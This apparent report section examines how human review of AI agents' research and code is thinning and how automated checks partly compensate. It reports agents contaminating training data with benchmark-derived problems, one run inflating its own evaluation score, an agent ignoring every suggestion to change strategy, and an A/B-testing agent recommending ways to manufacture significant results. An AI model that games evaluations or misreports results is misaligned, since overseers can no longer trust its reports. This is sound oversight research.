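These cases require very different amounts of knowledge and time from a reviewer. Anyone who opened MiniMax's script would have seen the comment about overfitting, so catching it took a minute and hardly any expertise. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public dataset that contains problems derived from HumanEval, which a reviewer would catch only if they knew the dataset's history or had time to investigate it.

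### When a human instruction helped

*What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,338 runs from the same benchmark. It distinguished an agent's strategy (its training method, data source and sequence of stages) from details such as the learning rate or example format. In the 900 runs where the agent started any training, the agents were good at fixing bugs and adjusting details, but they changed strategy in only 2.1% of steps from one training run to the next (74 of 3,557).

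The first strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually adjusted all of a model's weights, while Codex CLI usually trained a small set of additional weights. An agent's habits can therefore lead teams that use the same agent into the same mistake, as the S-PLUS default did.

To see what would lead an agent to revise its work, the team had a second agent review Opus 4.6's results. Opus 4.6 accepted all 22 of the reviewer's suggestions about details but none of the 21 to change strategy.

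A person's instruction to change methods improved the results. The team went back to the middle of three completed runs and told the agent to switch from imitating worked examples to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from those that turn out right. The final score on school mathematics problems was 65.2%, compared with 47.8% when the agent had continued by itself, and the score on HumanEval was 62.8%, compared with 52.0%. On a mathematics competition, the model solved two of 30 problems instead of none, which could be luck. When the team only asked the agent to reconsider its strategy, without suggesting another, it kept the old one all three times.

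Lim and colleagues chose when to intervene and which alternatives to suggest after seeing how the original runs had ended, so a supervisor working in real time would probably gain less. But a supervisor who could only say "think again" would have gained nothing. To control a run usefully, the supervisor had to understand what it was doing and know a better method.

Newer models may be more willing to change course, but they are not necessarily easier to supervise. The team used Opus 4.6 because, in preliminary runs, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 either gave erratic results or contaminated their training data. In one of six Fable 5 runs, the agent's own evaluation gave 13% on the mathematics competition, but the official evaluation gave zero.

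### What Anthropic's staff said

The companies that develop these agents also use them heavily. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of it. Some may have taken that phrase to mean no checking, and others a light check.

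The session records suggest that people were already supervising Claude less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest series of actions Claude took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2. The average number of human messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, although the tasks had become more complex.

The report describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills if they rely on it too much. One employee worried less about losing the ability to code independently than about losing the ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognised as a problem. Some staff did tasks without Claude to stay in practice.

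Others disputed that there was much to worry about:

- One said that exploring ideas faster had accelerated their learning.
- Another admitted to losing skills, but thought they would come back if needed.
- A third had lost only minor abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code well.
- A fourth said that worrying about getting rusty assumes that coding will return to the way it was before AI, and did not think it would.

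The fourth objection is a good argument against preserving the ability to write code for its own sake. It does not resolve the paradox, which is about judging code that someone or something else wrote. The second objection might resolve it, but only if the skill comes back quickly enough and people notice they need it.

The survey can't show how common these views were. Sixty-eight people responded to posts in internal chat channels, and 64 more came from 207 whom the researchers contacted directly. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people who replied. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part, and because the answers were not anonymous, employees may have described their employer's product more favorably. The researchers also did not test anyone's skill.

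Staff in Anthropic's study said that they produced much more and spent somewhat less time on most kinds of task, but Anthropic could not tell whether they used the saved time to check Claude's output, take on more projects or do something else. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened, and all of this extra work might need review.

### The laboratories' figures for 2026

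By 2026, agents were doing much more of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked.

That does not mean OpenAI did 3.1 times as much research. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, many agents can run at once, and more running time does not necessarily produce proportionally more research. The figure does give a rough idea of how much work reviewers face. A researcher who has two hours a day to supervise 24.8 hours of agent work has under five minutes for each agent-hour. Some of those hours may need little attention, for instance if the agent was waiting for a program to finish.

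Over the previous six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also says that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. But a person who intervenes because a test failed may not understand the code that was tested.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a different measure, which Anthropic published. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. According to Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes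 still needed a human to steer or contribute.

These numbers can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's measures running time, Anthropic's measures the share of work in which Claude had a particular role, and Google DeepMind's measures code changes. None of them measures the share of work that a person read and understood. A person could approve work led by Claude after reading every line or only glancing at a summary, and one short instruction might count as steering a code change.

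### Researchers who no longer read the code

Some researchers say they now read little of the code. In a statement that Bodkin and colleagues quote, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He thought his colleagues were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, said there was really no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. He believed people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

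An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic was at the third of his "steps of AI adoption" and pushing towards the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews check the agents' work and people manage only the exceptions.

These are believable accounts from people describing their own work, but there are only a few of them, and Bodkin and colleagues selected them while arguing for a new kind of audit. The accounts also suggest different causes. The person who posts as roon describes having no practical alternative, Selsam mentions ability and will, and Cherny describes a way of working that a company can choose.

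### Review comments in open-source projects

Outsiders can't see how thoroughly the laboratories review their own code, but they can see how thoroughly open-source projects review theirs. Contributors to these projects usually submit a change as a pull request, and other people can comment on individual lines before the project accepts it. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. These were all the public repositories of 179 AI developers and the AI-related repositories of 45 more general organisations. They compared January to March 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

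For the median regular contributor, lines of code submitted per quarter rose by 183%, from about 6,300 to 17,700. By the last quarter, 17% of pull requests carried a visible trace of AI, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

Another person reviewed close to 80% of accepted ordinary pull requests without a trace of AI, and that share barely changed over time. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace, but this gap disappeared when the team gave more weight to projects with more contributors. Review fell much more for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, from about half of their accepted changes in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026. Much of that drop came from changes in which projects were active, since the share was still 44% in repositories active throughout.

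Reviewers' comments became much sparser relative to the amount of code. The number per 1,000 lines fell by 54% for changes with no trace of AI and by 64% for those with one. Dividing the study's monthly counts gives a clearer picture of why, leaving out the bulk accounts:

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
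| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per change fell by about a quarter, while changes with no trace of AI became 65% longer and those with a trace became more than twice as long. Most of the fall in comments per line therefore came from longer changes. With the bulk accounts included, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments a month as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as many lines. Part of the growth in both totals came from new projects and contributors.

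Fewer comments need not mean that reviewers understood less. The line counts include files that a program generated and code copied from other projects, which few people would read anyway. Automated checks may have dealt with small faults before a person saw them, and cleaner code gives reviewers less to comment on. Reviewers may also have discussed a change in a meeting or asked an agent to explain it. The study counted only comments attached to particular lines, so it missed general remarks that reviewers wrote on the same page.

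The timing also makes it hard to blame AI alone. By October 2025, comments on changes with no trace of AI had already fallen by 28%, though only about 3% of pull requests that quarter showed any trace of it. Undetected AI use could explain some of this, but so could new contributors or different habits. Bodkin and colleagues treat such measures as a reason to investigate. They say that a fall does not prove poor understanding, and that figures can stay stable without good understanding because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it. The study did not count the defects that got through.

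### Too little time or too little skill

An error can get through review because nobody had time to look or because the person who looked did not recognise it. Suppose one change in ten contains a serious error, and a team has time to check 100 changes a quarter carefully enough to catch 80% of the serious errors in them. The table compares the effect of the team losing skill with the effect of agents quadrupling its output while the team checks 100 changes at random.

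| | Changes | Serious errors | Errors missed | Share of changes with a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 2 | 2% |
| Reviewers now catch only 40% | 100 | 10 | 6 | 6% |
| Four times the output, same skill | 400 | 40 | 32 | 8% |
| Four times the output, a quarter of the error rate | 400 | 10 | 8 | 2% |

In this example, the extra output does more damage than halving the reviewers' skill. More practice would help the team in the second row, but it could do little for the team in the third, where nobody opens 300 of the changes. That team needs more reviewers, less output or a good way to pick out the risky changes. If agents also make far fewer mistakes, as in the last row, each change is as reliable as before despite the lighter review, but the team misses four times as many errors in total.

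Most of the evidence from 2026 is better explained by reviewers having too little time than by their losing skill. Agents run for more hours than people work, changes have become longer, and comments have not kept up. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. But nobody has published figures on missed defects and review time per change, which would settle the question.

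The simplest way to tell whether reviewers miss errors for lack of time or lack of skill would be to give them faulty changes and unlimited time. If they find the errors as often as they used to, the problem is time. Otherwise, they have lost the skill or never had it. A shortage of time could also lead to a loss of skill, because people who are too busy to read code stop practising, and after a few years, giving them more time might not be enough.

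## How checking skills fade or never form when tools do the work

When engineers automate a chemical plant, they usually keep a person in the control room to watch the system and take over if it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that both jobs require practice that automation takes away.

Skills decline without use, so operators who have spent years watching a machine may have become beginners again. Yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Their knowledge of the plant also fades. Bainbridge thought people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so a classroom course would be a poor substitute. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

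Bainbridge also identified two problems that don't depend on losing skill. Manual operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who suddenly takes over from a computer lacks that feel. Even a motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to step in.

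Her paper is a short argument with little data of its own. If her argument holds for the hospital, an analyst who has supervised an AutoML tool for five years will be worse at spotting the return code than when she built models herself, and a colleague who has only ever used the tool may never learn to spot it.

### Four reasons for missing the same error

Suppose the analyst approves the readmission model without noticing the return code. The approval doesn't reveal why she missed it. There are at least four possible reasons, and each has a different remedy:

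| Reason | What a test would show | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| She has lost the skill | She used to find such errors, but now misses them even with the data in front of her and plenty of time | Practice |
| She never learned the skill | She misses them with the data and plenty of time, and always has | Teaching and practice |
| She deferred to the tool | She finds the error when nobody shows her the tool's score or warnings | Judging the data before seeing the score |
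| She had not followed the work | She finds the error after an hour with the tool's log | More time and a readable log |

The second problem has a recent name, "never-skilling", which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses as its title. The third is automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking.

Automation bias can affect people whose skills are intact. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which incorrect AI advice led to more wrong diagnoses than no advice. Experienced radiologists as well as novice physicians made these errors, often because they monitored the system or their own reasoning poorly. The absence of a warning can mislead in the same way. If a tool warns of leakage only when a column matches the outcome almost perfectly, an analyst who trusts it has a reason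 not to look for subtler leakage.

Deferring to a tool may keep people from learning. Yao describes an experiment in which recruiters who had a high-quality AI tool deferred to it and stopped improving.

### Learning a programming library with an AI assistant

Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant prevents people from learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request, while the rest had only the instructions and a web search.

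Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the library's concepts and could read, and find errors in, code that used the library.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the assistant made no difference. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

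The gap was widest on the debugging questions, which matter most for oversight, and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and there were only a few questions of each type, so this is weaker evidence than the overall result. They plausibly suggest that participants without AI may have learned to debug by fixing more errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user, and some of these errors were impossible to fix without understanding how Trio works.

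Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more, although Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, described the sample as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result applies to anyone learning something new, including a senior analyst who takes up an unfamiliar type of model.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

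| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
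| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 69%, about the same as the participants without AI, while the other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been stronger or more curious programmers to begin with, so these scores don't show that AI is harmless to people who ask for explanations. If they would have averaged 80% without AI, using it lowered their average by 11 points.

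In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke questioned whether the experiment proves that AI makes people slower as well as less knowledgeable. Shen and Tamkin's breakdown supports his doubt about speed. The nine participants who pasted in the AI's code finished fastest, while nine others who retyped it by hand took about as long as people without AI. Retyping did not noticeably improve their quiz scores.

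The experiment tested what people knew right after they had worked with the library for at most 35 minutes, for a flat fee. It used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require even less of the user. They also had difficulty keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite explicit warnings.

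### Other experiments on learning with AI

Nobody seems to have published an exact repeat of the Trio experiment, but researchers have tested the same question on other skills in several trials. The largest set of trials, reported by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, had 1,222 participants working on mathematics and reading. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the average harm to these participants' later unaided performance at about 0.42 standard deviations, and notes that it was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

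Fan also reviews a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice performance even more and caused no detectable loss in the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. So AI does not always impede learning, and the assistant's design seems to matter a great deal.

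Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve logic puzzles by putting six objects in order from a set of clues. During a 20-minute middle phase, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to learn one object's position from a simulated AI that was always right. Everyone then solved more puzzles without help. Between the first and last phases, people who never had access to the AI sped up by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.32 for those who could get help for a small point deduction.

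That difference is only suggestive, and all the groups were equally accurate at the end. Every group improved on average, so easy access to help may have slowed learning but did not erase a skill. The time people spent on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, while the number of requests did not. People also did better with help than they would without it, so an employer who judged a team's skill from its AI-assisted work could overestimate it.

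Yao looked for effects of AI use over years in the records of 10,419 people on Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick retries after an error. After ChatGPT's release, users who scored one standard deviation higher on these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain.

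Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no clear loss. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who practise with it and exclude those who let it replace practice. This explanation fits the laboratory results, but the measure is indirect, because someone could produce the same pattern without using AI, for instance by choosing easier problems.

Fan calls the underlying difficulty the "stock–formation gap". The usage records of AI companies cover millions of conversations, mostly by people applying skills they already have (the stock), and do not show whether anyone is forming new ones. The missing quantity is

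ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is what a person can do unaided before a period of using AI and K₁ is what they can do unaided afterwards, including on new problems and after a delay. Experiments can measure both, but usually on at most about a thousand people, most of them learners. The figures that AI laboratories publish about their agents' work have the same gap.

Some older and more specialised tools seem to have helped people learn. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Yao describes call-centre staff who, after using an AI assistant, handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. In a three-month trial with patent lawyers, senior lawyers who had used AI later outperformed a comparison group on a task without it. Junior lawyers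 who had used AI showed no average gain, but they were more likely than the comparison group to do either very well or badly, which suggests that AI sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

The participants in all these experiments were still learning. The most discussed evidence that AI erodes an existing skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres had introduced a system that flags adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the system in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

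The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), each doctor had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies beforehand, so inexperience can't explain the result.

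Other researchers quickly raised objections, and Margondai and colleagues collect several of them. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many have adenomas. The study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they search for growths. It also found no significant fall in the number of adenomas detected per procedure or in how often doctors found advanced growths, although one might expect such falls if the doctors had become less skilled. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a seasonal change or some other trend could also have contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

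The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73, meaning the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27%. Adjusting for other factors gave 0.69, so those factors do not explain the fall, although others might. The result for advanced growths is weak evidence against deskilling, because these growths are rarer and a study of this size could easily miss a change. The lack of a comparison group is a stronger objection. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also drew a reassuring conclusion from a different colonoscopy study.

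Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. The study's explanation, quoted in Scientific American, is that doctors used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. That describes a change in effort or attention. In a published reply, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research on automation bias. This bias could be involved if doctors had come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear, even with the system switched off. The patient is no better off either way, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully needs a different remedy from one who can no longer recognise an adenoma.

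An older study of office work seems closer to showing a real loss of skill. According to Scientific American, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues studied accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Pilots and faulty instruments

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills fade. They put 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation.

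The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. Most rarely or never practised with both the autopilot and the display that shows them how to steer switched off, yet they mostly stayed on course. Their control of speed slipped in busy moments. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which all of them had learned in training and none still practised. They could operate the old equipment, but often lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted height. Only one pilot made no significant error.

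The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults:

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| Heading indicator off | 15 | 10 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 |

Pilots who noticed a problem often still failed to prevent its consequences. Twelve pilots followed the faulty altimeter more than 300 feet from their assigned height, including all five who did not check another one. When the airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots let the plane slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off four or more times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

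Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study cannot prove that they had become worse. In an earlier experiment, published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested the same pilots again. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills declined significantly. This was deskilling in the strict sense, although it came from not flying at all rather than from using automation.

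Inattention may also explain part of the result. Casner and colleagues asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more often from the flight made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. They may have been distracted that day, or they may have stopped following the automation years earlier and let their skills fade. Supporting the second explanation would require tracking pilots over time.

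### Do these results apply to people who build models?

Checking a model is a mental skill, closer to navigation and diagnosis than to steering. If the results from pilots carry over, an analyst who hands the work to a tool might remember how to write the code for a regression but become slower to ask whether a column was available at discharge. However, almost all the pilots noticed the faults, because their instruments disagreed or the plane behaved oddly. The return code produces no such conflict, because it raises the score on both the training data and the test data. An analyst could therefore miss it even if she can still diagnose the problems she notices as well as before.

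A pilot has to act within seconds or minutes, whereas someone reviewing a model can usually stop and read the log. Reviewers with enough time should therefore find it easier than pilots to catch up on work they haven't followed.

The Trio experiment is closer to the subject, since much of model development is programming. But most of the errors that seem to have taught participants to debug either stopped the program or produced a warning, and leakage does neither. The civil-war researchers who filled in missing values before separating their test data got no signal that anything was wrong. If Bainbridge was right that people need feedback to learn, building models by hand may teach them to fix crashes without teaching them to notice silent failures. Automation would then take away less of this skill than the Trio results suggest, because ordinary practice had not been teaching much of it.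 Building by hand still gives people more chances to see an odd column or learn why the order of the steps matters.

The most closely related study may be one by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite. Consultants without a technical background could do data-science tasks better with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they no longer had it, so they had not learned to do the tasks themselves. Because they had no data-science skills to begin with, the study provides little evidence about whether trained data scientists lose theirs.

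Nobody appears to have tested how well data scientists detect faults such as leakage unaided, before they started using AutoML or agents and again some years later. There also seems to be no study that asked beginners who learned with these tools and similar beginners who learned by hand to check the same flawed models. Comments by some of Anthropic's staff about losing skills are untested impressions. The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger than the evidence that it makes experts worse, because it includes several randomised trials. However, those trials measured performance on quizzes, school mathematics and puzzles, not the ability to find a silent failure in a model.

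## Whether automated checks can make up for weaker human skill

Losing a skill weakens oversight only if someone still needs that skill. Few programmers today can write assembly language, the basic instructions that a processor carries out, and few need to, because compilers translate their code into it. If automated checks became as dependable as compilers, the hospital might no longer need an analyst who can spot the return code.

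### Why few people need to write assembly code

Chan and colleagues make this comparison when listing ways automation could help oversight. Higher-level languages let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as intended, so giving up assembly freed people to work on harder problems. They add that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle trouble. A few specialists who still understand assembly are enough to deal with these bugs, because everyone uses the same few compilers and one repair reaches every user.

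A compiler translates decisions a programmer has already made, and its translation can be checked against the definition of the programming language, which settles what each line should do. Model building may lack this advantage. An agent asked for "a readmission model" has to choose the patients, the columns and perhaps the moment of prediction itself, and there is no definition to compare those choices with.

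Agents leave better records than people do. Chan and colleagues cite agents' logs, written reasoning and internal activations, and note that a company can monitor an agent continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with an employee. Such records helped a language model find faults in the automated research that Luo and colleagues tested.

### Errors that a hundred mathematicians missed

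The best evidence that machines can find what experts overlooked comes from mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof, by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result is 43.1 million lines long.

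The work exposed errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom called 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to the project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the team used a different approach to avoid the faulty argument.

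Nobody has to read 43 million lines to trust the proof, because Lean's kernel, which does the checking, accepts a proof only if every step follows, no matter how many mistakes the agents made along the way. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which GPT-4 plans how a robot should stack blocks. A separate program approves a plan only if it obeys the rules and reaches the goal, so the robot carries out only valid plans, even if GPT-4 often proposes invalid ones.

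For tasks like these, automated checks can make up for weaker human skill. Parts of model development also allow exact checks, such as confirming that no patient number appears in both the training and the test data. But no program can work out from the hospital's table alone that clerks fill in the return code after discharge.

### Gates between the steps

Developers can still add checks that catch known mistakes. *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes EvoML, a system in which agents develop a model in four phases and may not start the next phase until their work passes a gate. At each gate, ordinary code checks whether the expected files exist in the right format and whether each program finished properly. A language model then uses written reference material on good practice to judge whether the work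 suits the task.

In one example, the agent rescaled CT scans with a method meant for MRI. The program ran and the files looked right, so the work passed the checks done by ordinary code. The language model then compared the method with the reference, found the mismatch and sent the work back, catching an error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues removed the gates to measure their effect. On outlining abdominal organs with few labelled examples, the score fell from 0.920 to 0.742, where 1 is a perfect match. On reconstructing MRI images, a similar score fell from 0.950 to 0.712. The score on the easiest task barely changed. Removing the gates also removed the automatic retries, so these differences reflect the combined effect of noticing errors and repairing them.

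Much of EvoML's knowledge came from people. Its procedures follow nnU-Net, an established workflow for medical images. When the team kept the gates but replaced those procedures with generic ones that the agent designed, the scores on the same two tasks fell to 0.715 and 0.797. Removing the gates had lowered the first score by about as much and the second by somewhat more. The gate could catch the CT error because someone had already worked out how to prepare CT scans and written it down. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many errors got past the gates.

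### Experts who write the procedure once

Meta has tried something similar with people who aren't experts. Its staff run A/B tests, showing different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 97 written procedures for this work, more than half of them for establishing whether a result can be trusted. The agent chooses which procedures to run, and ordinary code computes the numbers in its reports.

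Previously, colleagues had to consult a few experts to find out what a metric measured or why a result looked odd. Now an expert writes the procedure once and anyone can use it. The agent can also find problems that none of the 97 procedures cover. In one case, it took ten minutes to discover that a metric was counting some data twice. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have taken a day.

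However, the arrangement has weak points. If the agent doesn't load the relevant procedure, there is no warning. When the team connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it could not enforce a report format, the answers became noticeably less accurate. In several sessions, the agent recommended ways to manufacture a positive result, such as leaving out days with unfavourable readings. Some users had requested this, including one who asked whether any seven-day period was statistically significant.

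Searching through many comparisons for a significant result used to take an analyst hours, and now it takes seconds. If a change to the product does nothing and someone makes 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of search, but designing the audit required people who knew why such searches are misleading.

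The two studies suggest that a few experts can protect many people who have less expertise, which addresses the worry about newcomers. Neither study shows that expertise has become unnecessary. This protection also makes the organisation more dependent on those few experts. They have to update the procedures when the product or the data change, and their successors may have learned the work by using the agent. Daley and colleagues did not test whether users of the agent made fewer errors than people without it.

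### When the specification is wrong

Every automated check compares the work with a specification, which is a statement of what counts as correct. Even a perfect checker can't help if that statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

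Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement easier to prove than intended would be more dangerous, because Lean would then accept the proof.

A mathematician who knows Lean would see the problem with zero quickly. Other statements take longer to read. According to Xena, the statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the kernel cannot check that they describe the groups mathematicians have in mind. Xena presents the proof itself as the strongest evidence that they do. A mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have left a gap in the list and made the theorem false.

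The code may also prove something other than the result a reader cares about. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of the mathematical results it published in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Someone who read only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume the code proves more than it does.

In the readmission example, the specification was to maximize AUROC on the held-back rows, and the model with the return code did. A more powerful check against the same specification would also have approved the model. A rule that every value must have been known at discharge would help, but only if someone thought of it and recorded when staff fill in each column. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* makes the same point about filters that block unsafe actions, which stop only the violations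 that their model of the world can predict.

Software tests have this weakness as well. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) notes that a test that expects the wrong result will pass on faulty code that produces it. Developers often judge tests by whether they pass and how much of the code they run, so a test with this flaw looks sound to them.

### When builder and checker make the same mistake

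When work has no exact test, developers often have one language model check another. This helps only as far as the checker catches the errors the builder makes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often it does, because overall accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models contain a leak, and a checker approves all 950 sound models and 30 of the 50 faulty ones. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it misses 60% of the leaks.

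A checker that has seen the builder's work may copy its mistakes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models and had the models write tests for them. Tests that a model wrote before any code caught 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. The team chose to keep faults that were hard to expose, so both rates are probably lower than they would be for code in general. The gap is still a good reason to write tests first.

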